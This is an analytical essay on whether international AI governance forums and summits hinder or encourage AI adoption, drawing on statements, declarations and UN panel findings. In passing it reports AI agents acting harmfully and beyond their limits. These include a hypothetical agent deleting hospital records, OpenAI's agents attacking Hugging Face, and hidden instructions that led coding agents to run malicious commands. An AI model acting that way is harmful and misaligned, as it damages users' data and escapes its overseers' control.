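Cormann called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical piece of safety infrastructure for advanced AI. He wants developers to share information on failures and near misses so that others can learn from mistakes "before they scale globally". For example, if a hospital quickly reports that an AI agent has begun deleting patients' records after an update, hospitals abroad can switch the agent off before they lose any records. He thought the reporting system might grow into an international centre that passes alerts between governments and laboratories, without exposing companies that report in good faith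 to legal or commercial penalties. In Barbados in November 2026, Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Cormann said in his keynote that the OECD's count of AI incidents and hazards reported in the media rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025. The rise suggests there are plenty of cases to learn from, but it doesn't show that the average use of AI became more dangerous, because AI use and press interest also grew over those years.

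Defenders of the forums can also cite accident prevention in reply to the US point that caution in clinics does little to make laboratories safer. If a laboratory lost control of a model, a frightened government might impose a broad ban that kept AI out of clinics for years. Warnings about frontier development could therefore help adoption, provided that they led laboratories to take effective precautions.

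This reasoning would be wrong if a serious AI accident barely changed AI use and regulation, or if countries that shared incident reports kept having the same failures as often as countries that did not. One test is whether AI use fell after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Successful prevention is harder to detect because nobody can count the accidents that did not happen.

### Warnings now, safeguards later

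Governments may take years to agree on a safeguard after a UN official issues a warning, and public trust may fall while people have only the warning. Shortly before the Geneva Dialogue, Bengio told Kawamori, in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, that science "currently cannot guarantee" that ever more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Viola's statement on trust listed many dangers, including harm to children, attacks on power grids and financial risks. Guterres asked in November for a global framework within a year. Even if governments meet that deadline, the safeguards may come more than a year after the warnings in Geneva.

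One reply comes from Brad Smith of Microsoft, who said in New Delhi that people often disagree about a solution because they lack "a common understanding of the problem". If he is right, governments have to discuss the danger before they can agree on a safeguard. Defenders can add that people hear about AI's failures whatever the UN does, and that a forum that played down those failures would lose credibility at the next scandal.

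These are good reasons to tell governments about the dangers, but weaker reasons to tell the public, as Guterres did in Geneva, that some lines "once crossed, cannot be uncrossed". The objection therefore mainly weakens the claim about public trust. It hardly affects the arguments about compatible rules and incident reports, because officials and engineers can work on those without alarming anyone.

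### Promises that nobody can enforce

Many safeguards that forums produce are voluntary commitments, which people may reasonably doubt. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call, an appeal on AI safety and security. The heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, also signed it (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026). Its stated aim is to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, but CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

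Some supporters of the forums share this doubt. "We need guardrails to build trust," Guterres said in September 2026, adding that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The same criticism applies to other promises that nobody checks. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, said in New Delhi that even the best standards and laws are strong only on paper without an agency to enforce them.

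In defence of voluntary reporting, Cormann said that the reports under the Hiroshima framework offered the first comparable view of developers' practices in different countries. A careful reader can see which companies mention no outside testing. But the companies write these reports themselves, whereas the trust that Guterres admires in aviation and medicine rests on authorities that can ground an aircraft or withdraw a drug. His comparison is therefore a much stronger argument for regulators with such powers than for declarations. International forums could still help by agreeing on what national regulators should check, as governments already do for aviation, and this would not require the global regulator that US officials fear.

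### Whether trust comes before use

People who use AI a lot may trust it because they use it. Someone who has drafted a hundred letters with a chatbot knows roughly when it goes wrong, while a neighbour who has never used one knows about it only from the news. A survey would then find that trust and use are correlated even if trust had caused none of the use. Age, income or office work might also affect both.

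Companies' own evidence is limited because it comes from sellers of AI and customers who had already decided to buy it. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), for example, describes customers who have found that trustworthy AI is good for business. Firms that considered AI and declined it could best show whether distrust prevents adoption.

A defender can reply that trust and use may each increase the other. For example, a little trust persuades a nurse to try a tool, good results increase her trust, and she uses it more. An early gain in trust could then have a large effect, but so could a free trial or an order from the hospital's management, and either would be easier to arrange than an international agreement. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to measure trust before people start using AI and then follow the same people, or change trust in an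 experiment and see whether use changes.

### Common ground with Washington

The US government also treats trust as a condition of adoption, as Kratsios said in New Delhi. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House blamed slow uptake in sectors such as healthcare partly on distrust, complex regulation and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", as quoted in Goodwin's *America's AI Action Plan Emphasizes Governance and Risk Management* (2025). The last of these reasons is similar to Cormann's argument. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan Gaps and Opportunities* adds that the plan recognises the value of independent ways to evaluate AI, including testbeds and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision.

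Viola told the Geneva Dialogue that EU law intervenes only where the risk is too high or unacceptable. Both sides want tests that buyers can rely on, and neither is asking for as many rules as possible. They disagree about whether international bodies should help set those tests, and about how much testing is worth its cost. A requirement that gives a hospital a clear standard for buying an AI tool can also add regulatory complexity for the start-up that has to meet it.

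## The view that national interests decide and the forums follow

Kratsios and Guterres disagree about whether the forums slow adoption or speed it up, but both assume that the forums matter. A third view is that they hardly matter, because governments choose their AI policies for reasons of growth, security and domestic politics, and then steer the forums towards those policies. On this view, a more optimistic or better-informed UN would not lead more clinics to adopt AI.

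This view is plausible because a government may suffer badly if it loses investment or falls behind a rival's army, but faces almost no consequences for ignoring a summit declaration. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) says democracies turned from AI's risks to its opportunities that year because of the Trump administration's influence, rivalry with China, lobbying by AI companies, and growing evidence that AI makes money and helps armies. Most of these causes reflect economic or military incentives. He treats the Paris summit and the 2025 G7 meeting as signs of the change rather than causes of it.

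What looks like international influence may also have begun as one country's policy. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser whom Kraus cites, said the G7's Hiroshima code was "built heavily upon" promises that leading companies had already made to the Biden administration. If those companies follow the code, crediting the G7 probably gets the causation backwards. But the code may have been an outside influence on many members of the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, because the promises behind it were made elsewhere. Forums may therefore pass the policies of the strongest governments on to weaker ones.

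### What France and India wanted from their summits

Reverse causation is easiest to see at the AI summits, because the host chooses the theme and invites the guests.

France wanted investment, and Macron announced €109 billion of it on the first day of the Paris summit (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). In the same speech, he urged his audience to choose France and Europe for AI, adding that "this is exactly what this summit is about". Business France's investor brochure, *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), has the summit's dates on the cover and advertises 35 sites for data centres, spare nuclear power and a tax rebate on electricity.

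France had set this course more than a year before the Paris summit and about a year before Donald Trump's re-election, so neither event can have caused its change of position. Kraus recounts that France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules about 18 months later, in late 2023. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former digital minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral".

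The United States, as well as the host government, shaped the Paris summit. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the AI safety researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the United States insisted that the summit's statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The United States then refused to sign it anyway.

India wanted AI to be accessible and widely used. It has 1.4 billion people who might use AI and relies heavily on foreign companies for the most advanced models, so it gains more from cheap computing power than from debates about controlling models that others build. In New Delhi, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for AI to be democratised, especially for the Global South, and said that India sees fortune in AI where others see fear. According to PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the summit "aims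 to position India as a leader in the field of AI".

In India too, the policy came before the summit. The government was already renting out more than 38,000 advanced chips at 65 rupees an hour, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026). Its technology minister announced another 20,000 at the summit, and by the end of the week he claimed more than $250 billion in investment commitments, as Reuters reported in *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India*. Neither this total nor Macron's shows how much investment a summit causes, because companies may save their announcements for an event that will get press coverage.

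The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, although it had refused to sign the one in Paris a year earlier. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) points to the New Delhi text's references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, so the United States seems to have signed more because the wording had moved closer to its position than because its position had changed.

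Summits can also get credit for work that governments had already begun. A timeline by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, places the founding of Britain's AI safety institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. But Kraus traces the institute to a taskforce that Britain had funded with £100 million earlier that year.

Timing is not conclusive, though, because a government may change its policy in anticipation of a summit. France launched its own institute for AI evaluation and security in January 2025, a month before it hosted its summit. Business France presented the institute as a way to join the international network of safety institutes. France was keen on investment, and its national interests alone don't obviously explain why it founded the institute or why it did so at that time.

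### Summits as ceremony

People who think the forums change little fall into two camps, which want almost opposite things. One camp, the summit sceptics, sees the meetings as largely ceremonial and expects them to stay that way. Its members can point to plenty of ceremony. A DJ closed the first day in Paris. On the first day in New Delhi, more than 250,000 Indian students pledged to use AI responsibly, and the organisers submitted the pledges to Guinness World Records.

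*The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) is the best-known version of this criticism. It was published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American foreign-policy think tank, but the view is the author's own. Csernatoni attacks "AI summit pageantry", grand gatherings that often produce only symbolic declarations and voluntary commitments. She calls it a symptom of a race in which states, international organisations and technology companies compete to set rules that suit themselves, which lets companies pick whichever guidelines they like. She objects that the spectacle hides the lack of enforceable rules. Because she wants summits to lead to binding agreements, she also partly shares the opposing view that forums can shape national policy.

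Leicht is more thoroughly sceptical. In *What AI Summits Are For*, written on his way to New Delhi, he argues that the summits will not produce international governance, for two reasons. The first is that AI now touches too much of politics for any specialised forum to contain, and the Republican National Convention may matter as much to AI as any AI summit. The second is that the United States and China will govern the underlying technology and resist outsiders who try to set its pace. He thinks other countries should use the summits to compare national strategies and make trade deals.

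### Safety advocates who want stronger forums

The other camp regrets that the forums are weak. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, complained that the Paris summit had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. He dismissed the summit's declaration as "appeasing words that lack substance" (Davies, *'Devoid of any meaning'*, 2025) and wanted the next summit to "reset the conversation". Ó hÉigeartaigh describes organisations hastily moving their presentations on security threats to hotels around Paris, while the summit relegated discussion of the International AI Safety Report to a back room.

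Tegmark also said that countries didn't sign because the declaration was weak. Britain gave a reason consistent with this, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. But his explanation doesn't fit the United States, which had reportedly demanded some of the omissions that safety advocates deplored.

These critics accept that national interests drive most governments. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, blames "national self-interest" for derailing the meeting and argues that this is why binding agreements are necessary. The reasoning rests on a collective action problem, in which each country does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. As an invented example, suppose ten countries can each save $1 billion by letting their companies skip safety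 tests, but each country that does so adds $0.3 billion of expected damage to every one of the ten, including itself. Skipping the tests leaves a country $0.7 billion better off, whatever the others do. If all ten skip them, each saves $1 billion but suffers $3 billion of expected damage, a net loss of $2 billion.

A declaration with no penalties leaves these sums unchanged, but an agreement that reliably cost a country more than $0.7 billion for skipping the tests would make testing worthwhile. A sceptic like Leicht would reply that the leading powers won't sign such an agreement, because each hopes to win the race and sees the tests as a handicap. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether the leading powers can come to see the danger as shared. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested in 2025 that a major security incident might persuade them. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents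 attacked Hugging Face, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems. Their call, reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, does not itself penalise countries that skip the tests.

Safety advocates also differ over the remedy. The Future of Life Institute wants more frequent summits because AI changes too fast for a yearly meeting. It also urges emerging economies to use their combined market power to demand safety documents from foreign AI companies, a proposal that appeals to national interest. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks steering the summits back to Bletchley's goals would be a mistake. He prefers separate talks on the security of the most advanced models, which might suit the US government better because they would not require broad regulation.

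Both camps contradict Kratsios on adoption. Forums too weak to restrain a few large laboratories are unlikely to be holding back millions of ordinary users through government policy. His complaint would be more plausible if the safety advocates got the forums they want, but even then, the rules these advocates propose are mostly for companies developing the most advanced models, not for users of existing ones.

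### What summits may leave behind

One reply to both camps is that a small institution can outlast the politics that created it. The United States founded its AI safety institute under President Biden, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept it, and in March 2026 Brookings reported that it still convened the international network of such bodies. By contrast, the AI Elections Accord, which AI companies made at the Munich Security Conference in 2024, was only a pledge to limit AI's risks to elections. Kraus notes that it expired at the end of that year and that there was no effort to replace it at the next conference. Unlike a pledge, an institute cannot simply lapse, because it has staff and a budget and someone has to decide to close it.

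The American institute survived, but its duties changed. They now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies by foreign governments, which was not an aim of the Bletchley summit. On the national-interest view, the administration kept the institute because it had found a use for it. That is probably true, but the institute's expertise in testing advanced models will be available to a later government with other priorities.

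Officials may also learn from one another in ways that communiqués don't record. Many of the delegates at Bletchley were meeting for the first time, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), and an official who has met her foreign counterparts knows whom to call when a model causes problems. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president, attended all four summits. In a podcast interview, *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), he recalls that eradicating smallpox and protecting the ozone layer also took many meetings at which people wondered whether they had achieved anything. He chose successful examples, and plenty of other meetings led nowhere. He is also not a neutral judge, because Carnegie's staff helped with parts of the Bletchley summit. Still, his point that results can take time is fair, since the first summit took place only three years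 ago.

The strongest objection to this view seems to be that governments with little expertise of their own may borrow from international texts. A ministry that wants growth still has to decide how to define an AI system and which medical uses to check first. A team of three officials might well borrow the OECD's definition because writing one would take months. National interests would then explain why the country has an AI law, but much of the law's content would come from an international text. Studies that compare many countries' policies would be needed to show how often this happens.

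Leicht comes close to conceding that summits have an effect of their own. He thinks most countries are far behind the United States in understanding what AI will do to them, and hopes that summits can help close the gap. If talk at a summit can change what a government believes its interests are, it can influence even a government that acts purely from self-interest.

### How to tell this view from the other two

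Almost any policy serves some national interest, so this view is easy to fit to the facts afterwards. In late 2026, for example, after talks in Paris with about 50 participants, Macron prioritised independent assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). French interests could explain this as readily as they explained the investment drive of 2025. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which Business France's brochure had earlier listed among the companies with a base in France. Mistral signed the resulting Paris Call, as Stanciuc reports, so it can't have seen the text as much of a threat. But three years of international discussion might also have persuaded Macron, and the change in priorities doesn't by itself show which explanation is right.

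To test this view fairly, researchers would need to state in advance which interests count, such as the size of a country's AI industry, the party in power, the military threats it faces and any recent AI accidents at home. They could then look for countries where none of these had changed but policy moved towards a forum's recommendations soon after a meeting. Several such cases would count against the view that interests decide. The growth of AI use after the policy change would help to separate the other two views. Kratsios's argument would gain support if the new policies were restrictive and use then grew more slowly than in similar countries, while Guterres's would gain support if the policies made the rules clearer and use grew faster.

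The changes of host offer a way to test whether the summits influence national policy. Kenya, for example, probably had little say in Britain's decision to hold a summit about safety or France's decision to hold one about investment. If countries like Kenya set up safety programmes after the British summit and cut them after the French one, while little changed at home, that would suggest the summits had influenced them. However, Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and pressure from Washington could produce the same pattern. Comparing countries that attended with similar ones that stayed away would help separate the two effects, because both groups would have felt that pressure.

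All these tests concern governments. Even if national interests explained every AI law, the forums could still affect adoption by changing people's beliefs about AI. To rule that out, researchers would have to find that trust in AI and use of it did not change among people who heard about the forums' discussions of risk.

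## How much of what the forums say is about risk

The fear argument assumes that international forums spend much of their time on speculative risks. Kratsios offered no count to support this, and his critics do not seem to have offered one either. The UN tallied the General Assembly statements that mentioned AI in September 2026, but that tally does not show how many were about risk. It counts a president who praised AI for improving harvests the same as one who feared a catastrophe.

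The forums' main texts are short enough to examine directly. Here, a risk counts as speculative if nobody has yet documented the harm outside a laboratory. A pandemic engineered with AI's help is speculative by this definition, but deepfakes and AI-assisted hacking are not. Since the attack on Hugging Face, only the more extreme forms of losing control over AI agents are still speculative.

### From safety to action to impact

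The declarations from the AI summits have changed along with the summits' names. Britain called the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit, France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India chose the name AI Impact Summit for 2026.

| Summit | On danger | On growth | On access | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | "Pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China |
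| Paris, February 2025 | Risks to the integrity of information; market concentration | Conditions in which AI innovation can thrive | First on the list of priorities | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; China, but not the US or the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Trusted" and "resilient" AI among the aims | AI for economic growth and social good | Benefits for all humanity | 88 countries and organisations at first, later 91; both the US and China |

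*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses "risk" or a variant of it 18 times. The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories, uses it once. The Paris text is shorter, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. Mentions of the digital divide rose from one to three. Word counts are crude, since "risk-based policies" counts the same as a warning of disaster, but drafting style is unlikely to explain such a large drop in mentions of risk.

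The Bletchley Declaration comes closest to what Kratsios describes. Its signatories feared that people would misuse the most capable models or lose control of them, and they worried especially about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Much of that was speculative in 2023. But they attached these fears to frontier development and were more hopeful about AI in daily life, which they wanted to see used in health, education and other public services, with attention to bias, privacy and fairness. As a whole, the declaration gave governments good reason to press laboratories for safety tests, but no obvious reason to stop buying tools such as software that reads X-rays.

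The signatories in Paris acknowledged the safety work done at the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. They then announced a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network to study its effects on jobs. The one danger they promised to keep addressing under the heading of trust and safety was AI's existing effect on the integrity of information.

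The two best-known refusals to sign the Paris text, by Britain and the United States, had little to do with fear. Britain wanted more on national security, so it objected partly because the text contained too little about danger. The United States reportedly wanted three subjects left out. The final text omits one of them, existential risk, but refers to the UN General Assembly and includes a passage on AI and energy. If that report is right, the United States refused to sign even though it got the omission that matters most to the argument about fear.

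The New Delhi declaration opens with the principle of welfare and happiness for all, according to the text in NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* summarises the rest as a call for shared benefits, international cooperation, respect for national sovereignty, and accessible and trustworthy AI. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that India's technology minister initially said 86 countries and two international organisations supported it. Negotiations seem to have run late. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that most people expected the declaration on the Friday, but it was released late on the Saturday, with both American and Chinese support. The article described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

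Kratsios therefore complained about an atmosphere of fear at a summit whose declaration contained very little of it. He doubted how deep the summits' change of theme went, and the declarations are not enough to tell whether he was right, because a text that 88 parties must accept leaves out whatever a powerful party objects to. The declaration may contain little about danger because of American pressure as much as a change of mood, and the speeches and side events could still have been gloomy.

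### What governments asked for in Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue is the better test, since Kratsios named it. More than 3,000 people attended the first session on 6 and 7 July 2026, among them delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the event. The organisers grouped the seven topics in the mandate into four themes:

- AI's opportunities and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
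- AI divides, including capacity-building, access and digital foundations
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including the compatibility of different countries' approaches
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

The four topics are evenly split, at least by name. Safety and rights lead to discussion of harm, while opportunities and divides lead mostly to discussion of getting more AI to more people. Speculative risk isn't named in any of the four, though it fits easily under safety.

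By the end of April, the consultation held beforehand had received 1,532 written submissions from governments, companies, academics, campaigners and others. According to a UN press release that IT-Online reprinted, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others ranked safety first. Capacity-building means acquiring the skills, data, computing power and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. So the pressure to discuss safety came largely from outside government, and the people who write national laws mainly wanted help getting more out of AI.

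That counts against the idea that forums frighten ministries into caution, but the evidence is limited, because the participants chose to take part and a ranking doesn't show how much they cared about the items below the top one. Capacity and safety also overlap. In one of the thematic sessions, Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research studio Digital Futures Lab in Goa, called the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides", according to eTrade for all. A ministry that asks for capacity may want engineers to build a farming app, or inspectors who can tell whether a foreign one works.

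Afterwards the co-chairs listed four points on which they thought views were converging. The first was that AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access. The second was that gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills still decide which countries benefit. The third was that human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth was that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Catastrophe and loss of control are not on the list, although delegates heard about both in Geneva. The list covers only points on which there is little dispute.

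The delegations' own statements have a similar emphasis. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), in which three scholars compare these statements, finds one recurring theme that could produce real commitments: universal access to AI together with the ability to set conditions on it. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights, but the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention them. The scholars also found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security.

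Guterres's opening speech, which warned of an experiment on whole societies, was much darker than this. People who followed the Dialogue through headlines about the secretary-general would have got the impression that Kratsios describes, while those who read the delegations' papers would have thought the meeting was about access. A fair count would have to include both the speech and the papers, and perhaps give more weight to whichever reached more people.

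The other meetings that summer were similarly mixed. Tanner and colleagues report that AI talks at the G7 summit in Évian centred on supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure, apart from a declaration on protecting children online. In Shanghai, China's planning agency released a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, one of which was security governance. At a discussion that Brookings held later in July, several participants thought the UN scientific panel had given the UN something to say about safety and security, beyond capacity-building, which they evidently regarded as its usual subject.

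### The scientific panel's findings

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the panel's first assessment, written in about a month and a half and released on 1 July, days before the Dialogue. It covers capabilities, benefits, harms and adoption, and much of it is about unequal access to AI. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption in the Global South lags far behind the North. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI clusters and China has 15 per cent. According to one study the panel cites, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

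The benefits it describes tend to depend on more than the software. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and has saved the sight of thousands. It worked because an existing network of clinics made sure that patients got follow-up treatment. Elsewhere the technology is not ready. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A clinic there would have good reason to hold off using such a tool, whether or not it had heard anything from the UN about AI.

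Most of the harms in the report have already happened. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Chatbots that flatter and agree with their users have been linked to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. In one set of tests, instructions hidden in documentation or code caused widely used AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

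The panel also raises serious speculative risks. It finds that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But only one of the 12 paragraphs in the executive summary deals mainly with future dangers. The subjects on which the panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions include AI-assisted pandemics and AI's effect on jobs. The evidence on jobs conflicts. Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of about 15 per cent, while Danish data show almost no effect.

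The panel attributes slow adoption to high upfront costs, uncertainty about risks and returns, difficulty finding a worthwhile use, and resistance to change. Teachers who don't use AI most often cite a lack of knowledge and skills. International warnings are not among these causes, although "uncertainty about risks" could partly reflect them.

The launch was more alarming than the report. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that "pace is not slowing, the power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed", according to a United Nations transcript. All three points concern frontier development. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty scientists who have to agree do not settle on the most alarming claim.

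The panel made no policy recommendations, and reporters pressed its co-chairs on this. One asked why they had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and get in the way of presenting the evidence. Ressa thought that leaving them out made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila alike. This is a sensible division of labour, and it means the panel did not advise any ministry to delay AI in its hospitals or schools.

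However, the report does state that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which most readers would take as advice. Guterres also drew his own conclusion from the findings when he introduced the co-chairs to the press, telling governments not to wait. An official who heard him might reasonably have thought that the UN's scientists were urging new rules.

The panel's influence on the forums may grow. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) proposes that the new co-chairs use the panel's work to guide the consultations for the 2027 session and the structure of the meeting. If they do, the panel's choice of topics will partly determine how much time governments spend on risk. The briefs the panel planned in July were on subjects such as child safety, the environment and whether governance measures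 work, none of which is especially speculative.

### The turn back towards risk in autumn 2026

By September, discussion at the UN had shifted toward risk. Days before the General Assembly opened, Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and inequality. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, the Center on International Cooperation reports. France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Outside the UN, there were growing calls, including from heads of AI companies, to "pace the frontier" by slowing the development of more capable models.

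Kratsios's description thus fits the autumn of 2026 much better than it fitted February, when he gave it, but the fit is still imperfect. The autumn discussion was less speculative than the talk at Bletchley because it followed the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusion into an Australian government database. It was also overwhelmingly about frontier development. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September with the support of 22 leaders, asks for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a study of whether to create an international institution. These demands apply to companies with new models rather than to schools that use existing ones.

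Most developing countries spoke about adopting AI, building the capacity to adopt it, or helping to write its rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven governments, and none of the passages it quotes is mainly a warning about the technology itself. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, feared that the digital divide would become an AI divide, and asked for skills, technology transfer and affordable access. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, made the same comparison and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, which her country mines. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. South Africa and Barbados wanted a share in writing the rules, and Turkey wanted a UN convention on AI. The journalists chose which eleven governments to include,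 so the statements are examples rather than a representative sample.

Nigeria's criticism went furthest. Its vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." The remark shows that the US government is not alone in finding the international conversation too fearful, and the complaint carries more weight from a country that endorsed both the Bletchley and the Paris texts. But it also shows that Nigeria was still defiant after three years of warnings, which have not frightened it away from AI. Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate pre-emptively, seems equally unmoved.

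At the Security Council meeting, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said that his country took the calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". For example, if the leading companies agreed to stop at their current level, and governments then required every new model to pass tests that only those companies could afford, a laboratory in Lahore could not catch up. Pakistani hospitals would depend on whatever the incumbents chose to sell them, at the incumbents' price. In New Delhi, Kratsios had made almost the same point about incumbents. Dar's version is more careful because it identifies, without relying on fear, how a policy aimed at frontier development could end up limiting adoption in poorer countries.

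Some designs for a slowdown would avoid what worries him. A limit only on models more capable than any that exist now would leave Pakistani developers free to build up to the current frontier, and open models already released would stay available. But a rule restricting the export of existing models would cause the harm he fears. The calls for pacing therefore have to be judged by their details, and few were available in September.

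The Paris Call of 9 November combined the two subjects. Its stated aim is safe adoption, but it is mostly about frontier development, since only developers can build the shutdown mechanisms that the signatories promised. It gives a hospital that uses AI no new duty, and the only new reason for alarm might be that reliable shutdown mechanisms are so far only promised.

Guterres's appeal of 23 November is harder to classify, because the global framework he wants for managing AI's risks could cover a hospital's chatbot as well as an AI laboratory's next model. A framework limited to the most capable systems would hardly affect adoption, while one that set conditions for using AI in medicine, hiring or schools would affect it directly, for better or worse. Governments have not yet chosen between the two.

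## Whether national policies follow international agreements

Researchers have compared AI strategies, rules and programmes across dozens of countries to see whether governments act on international agreements. They have found many similarities, but explaining them is much harder than documenting them.

### Four ways a policy can spread

Researchers usually name four mechanisms of policy diffusion: learning, competition, coercion and the imitation of accepted norms. Das and Guha (2026) give much the same list in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*.

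Governments can learn from one another by studying what others have done and copying what seems useful. *Unpacking the 'AI wardrobe'*, an article by a research team at George Mason University, reports that Spain built its national AI plan around broad objectives called *ejes*, or axes, and that some Latin American plans adopted the same emphasis. The team hypothesizes that these countries learned from Spain through a shared language and old colonial ties. Its only direct evidence of contact is that Spanish and Latin American officials attended the same AI conference in 2023.

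Competition influences policy when governments fear losing investment, skilled people or sales to a rival. If Kenya gave AI companies a tax break, for example, Nigeria might match it even if Nigerian officials thought tax breaks wasted money. A large market can also influence other countries' policies. Companies that sell AI in the EU must meet its rules, and other governments may copy those rules so that their own exporters have only one set to follow.

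*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute over how strong this pull is for AI. The argument that it is weak is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full European paperwork only to Europeans, which costs little. The argument that it is strong is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and a separate model for each market would be expensive. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* contrasts the market explanation with one in which regulators learn from each other. Either mechanism could explain why a country copied an EU rule, even when the copying is plain.

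Coercion means that a stronger government or body penalizes a country for refusing to adopt a policy. The nearest AI example is EU law, which binds every member state, including any that voted against it. But the members agreed to the treaties that give the EU this power, so calling it coercion somewhat overstates it. A lender that refused a loan until a country passed an AI law would be a clearer case. Most of the international forums have no comparable power. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, recommended in 2021 that its members apply its text on AI ethics voluntarily.

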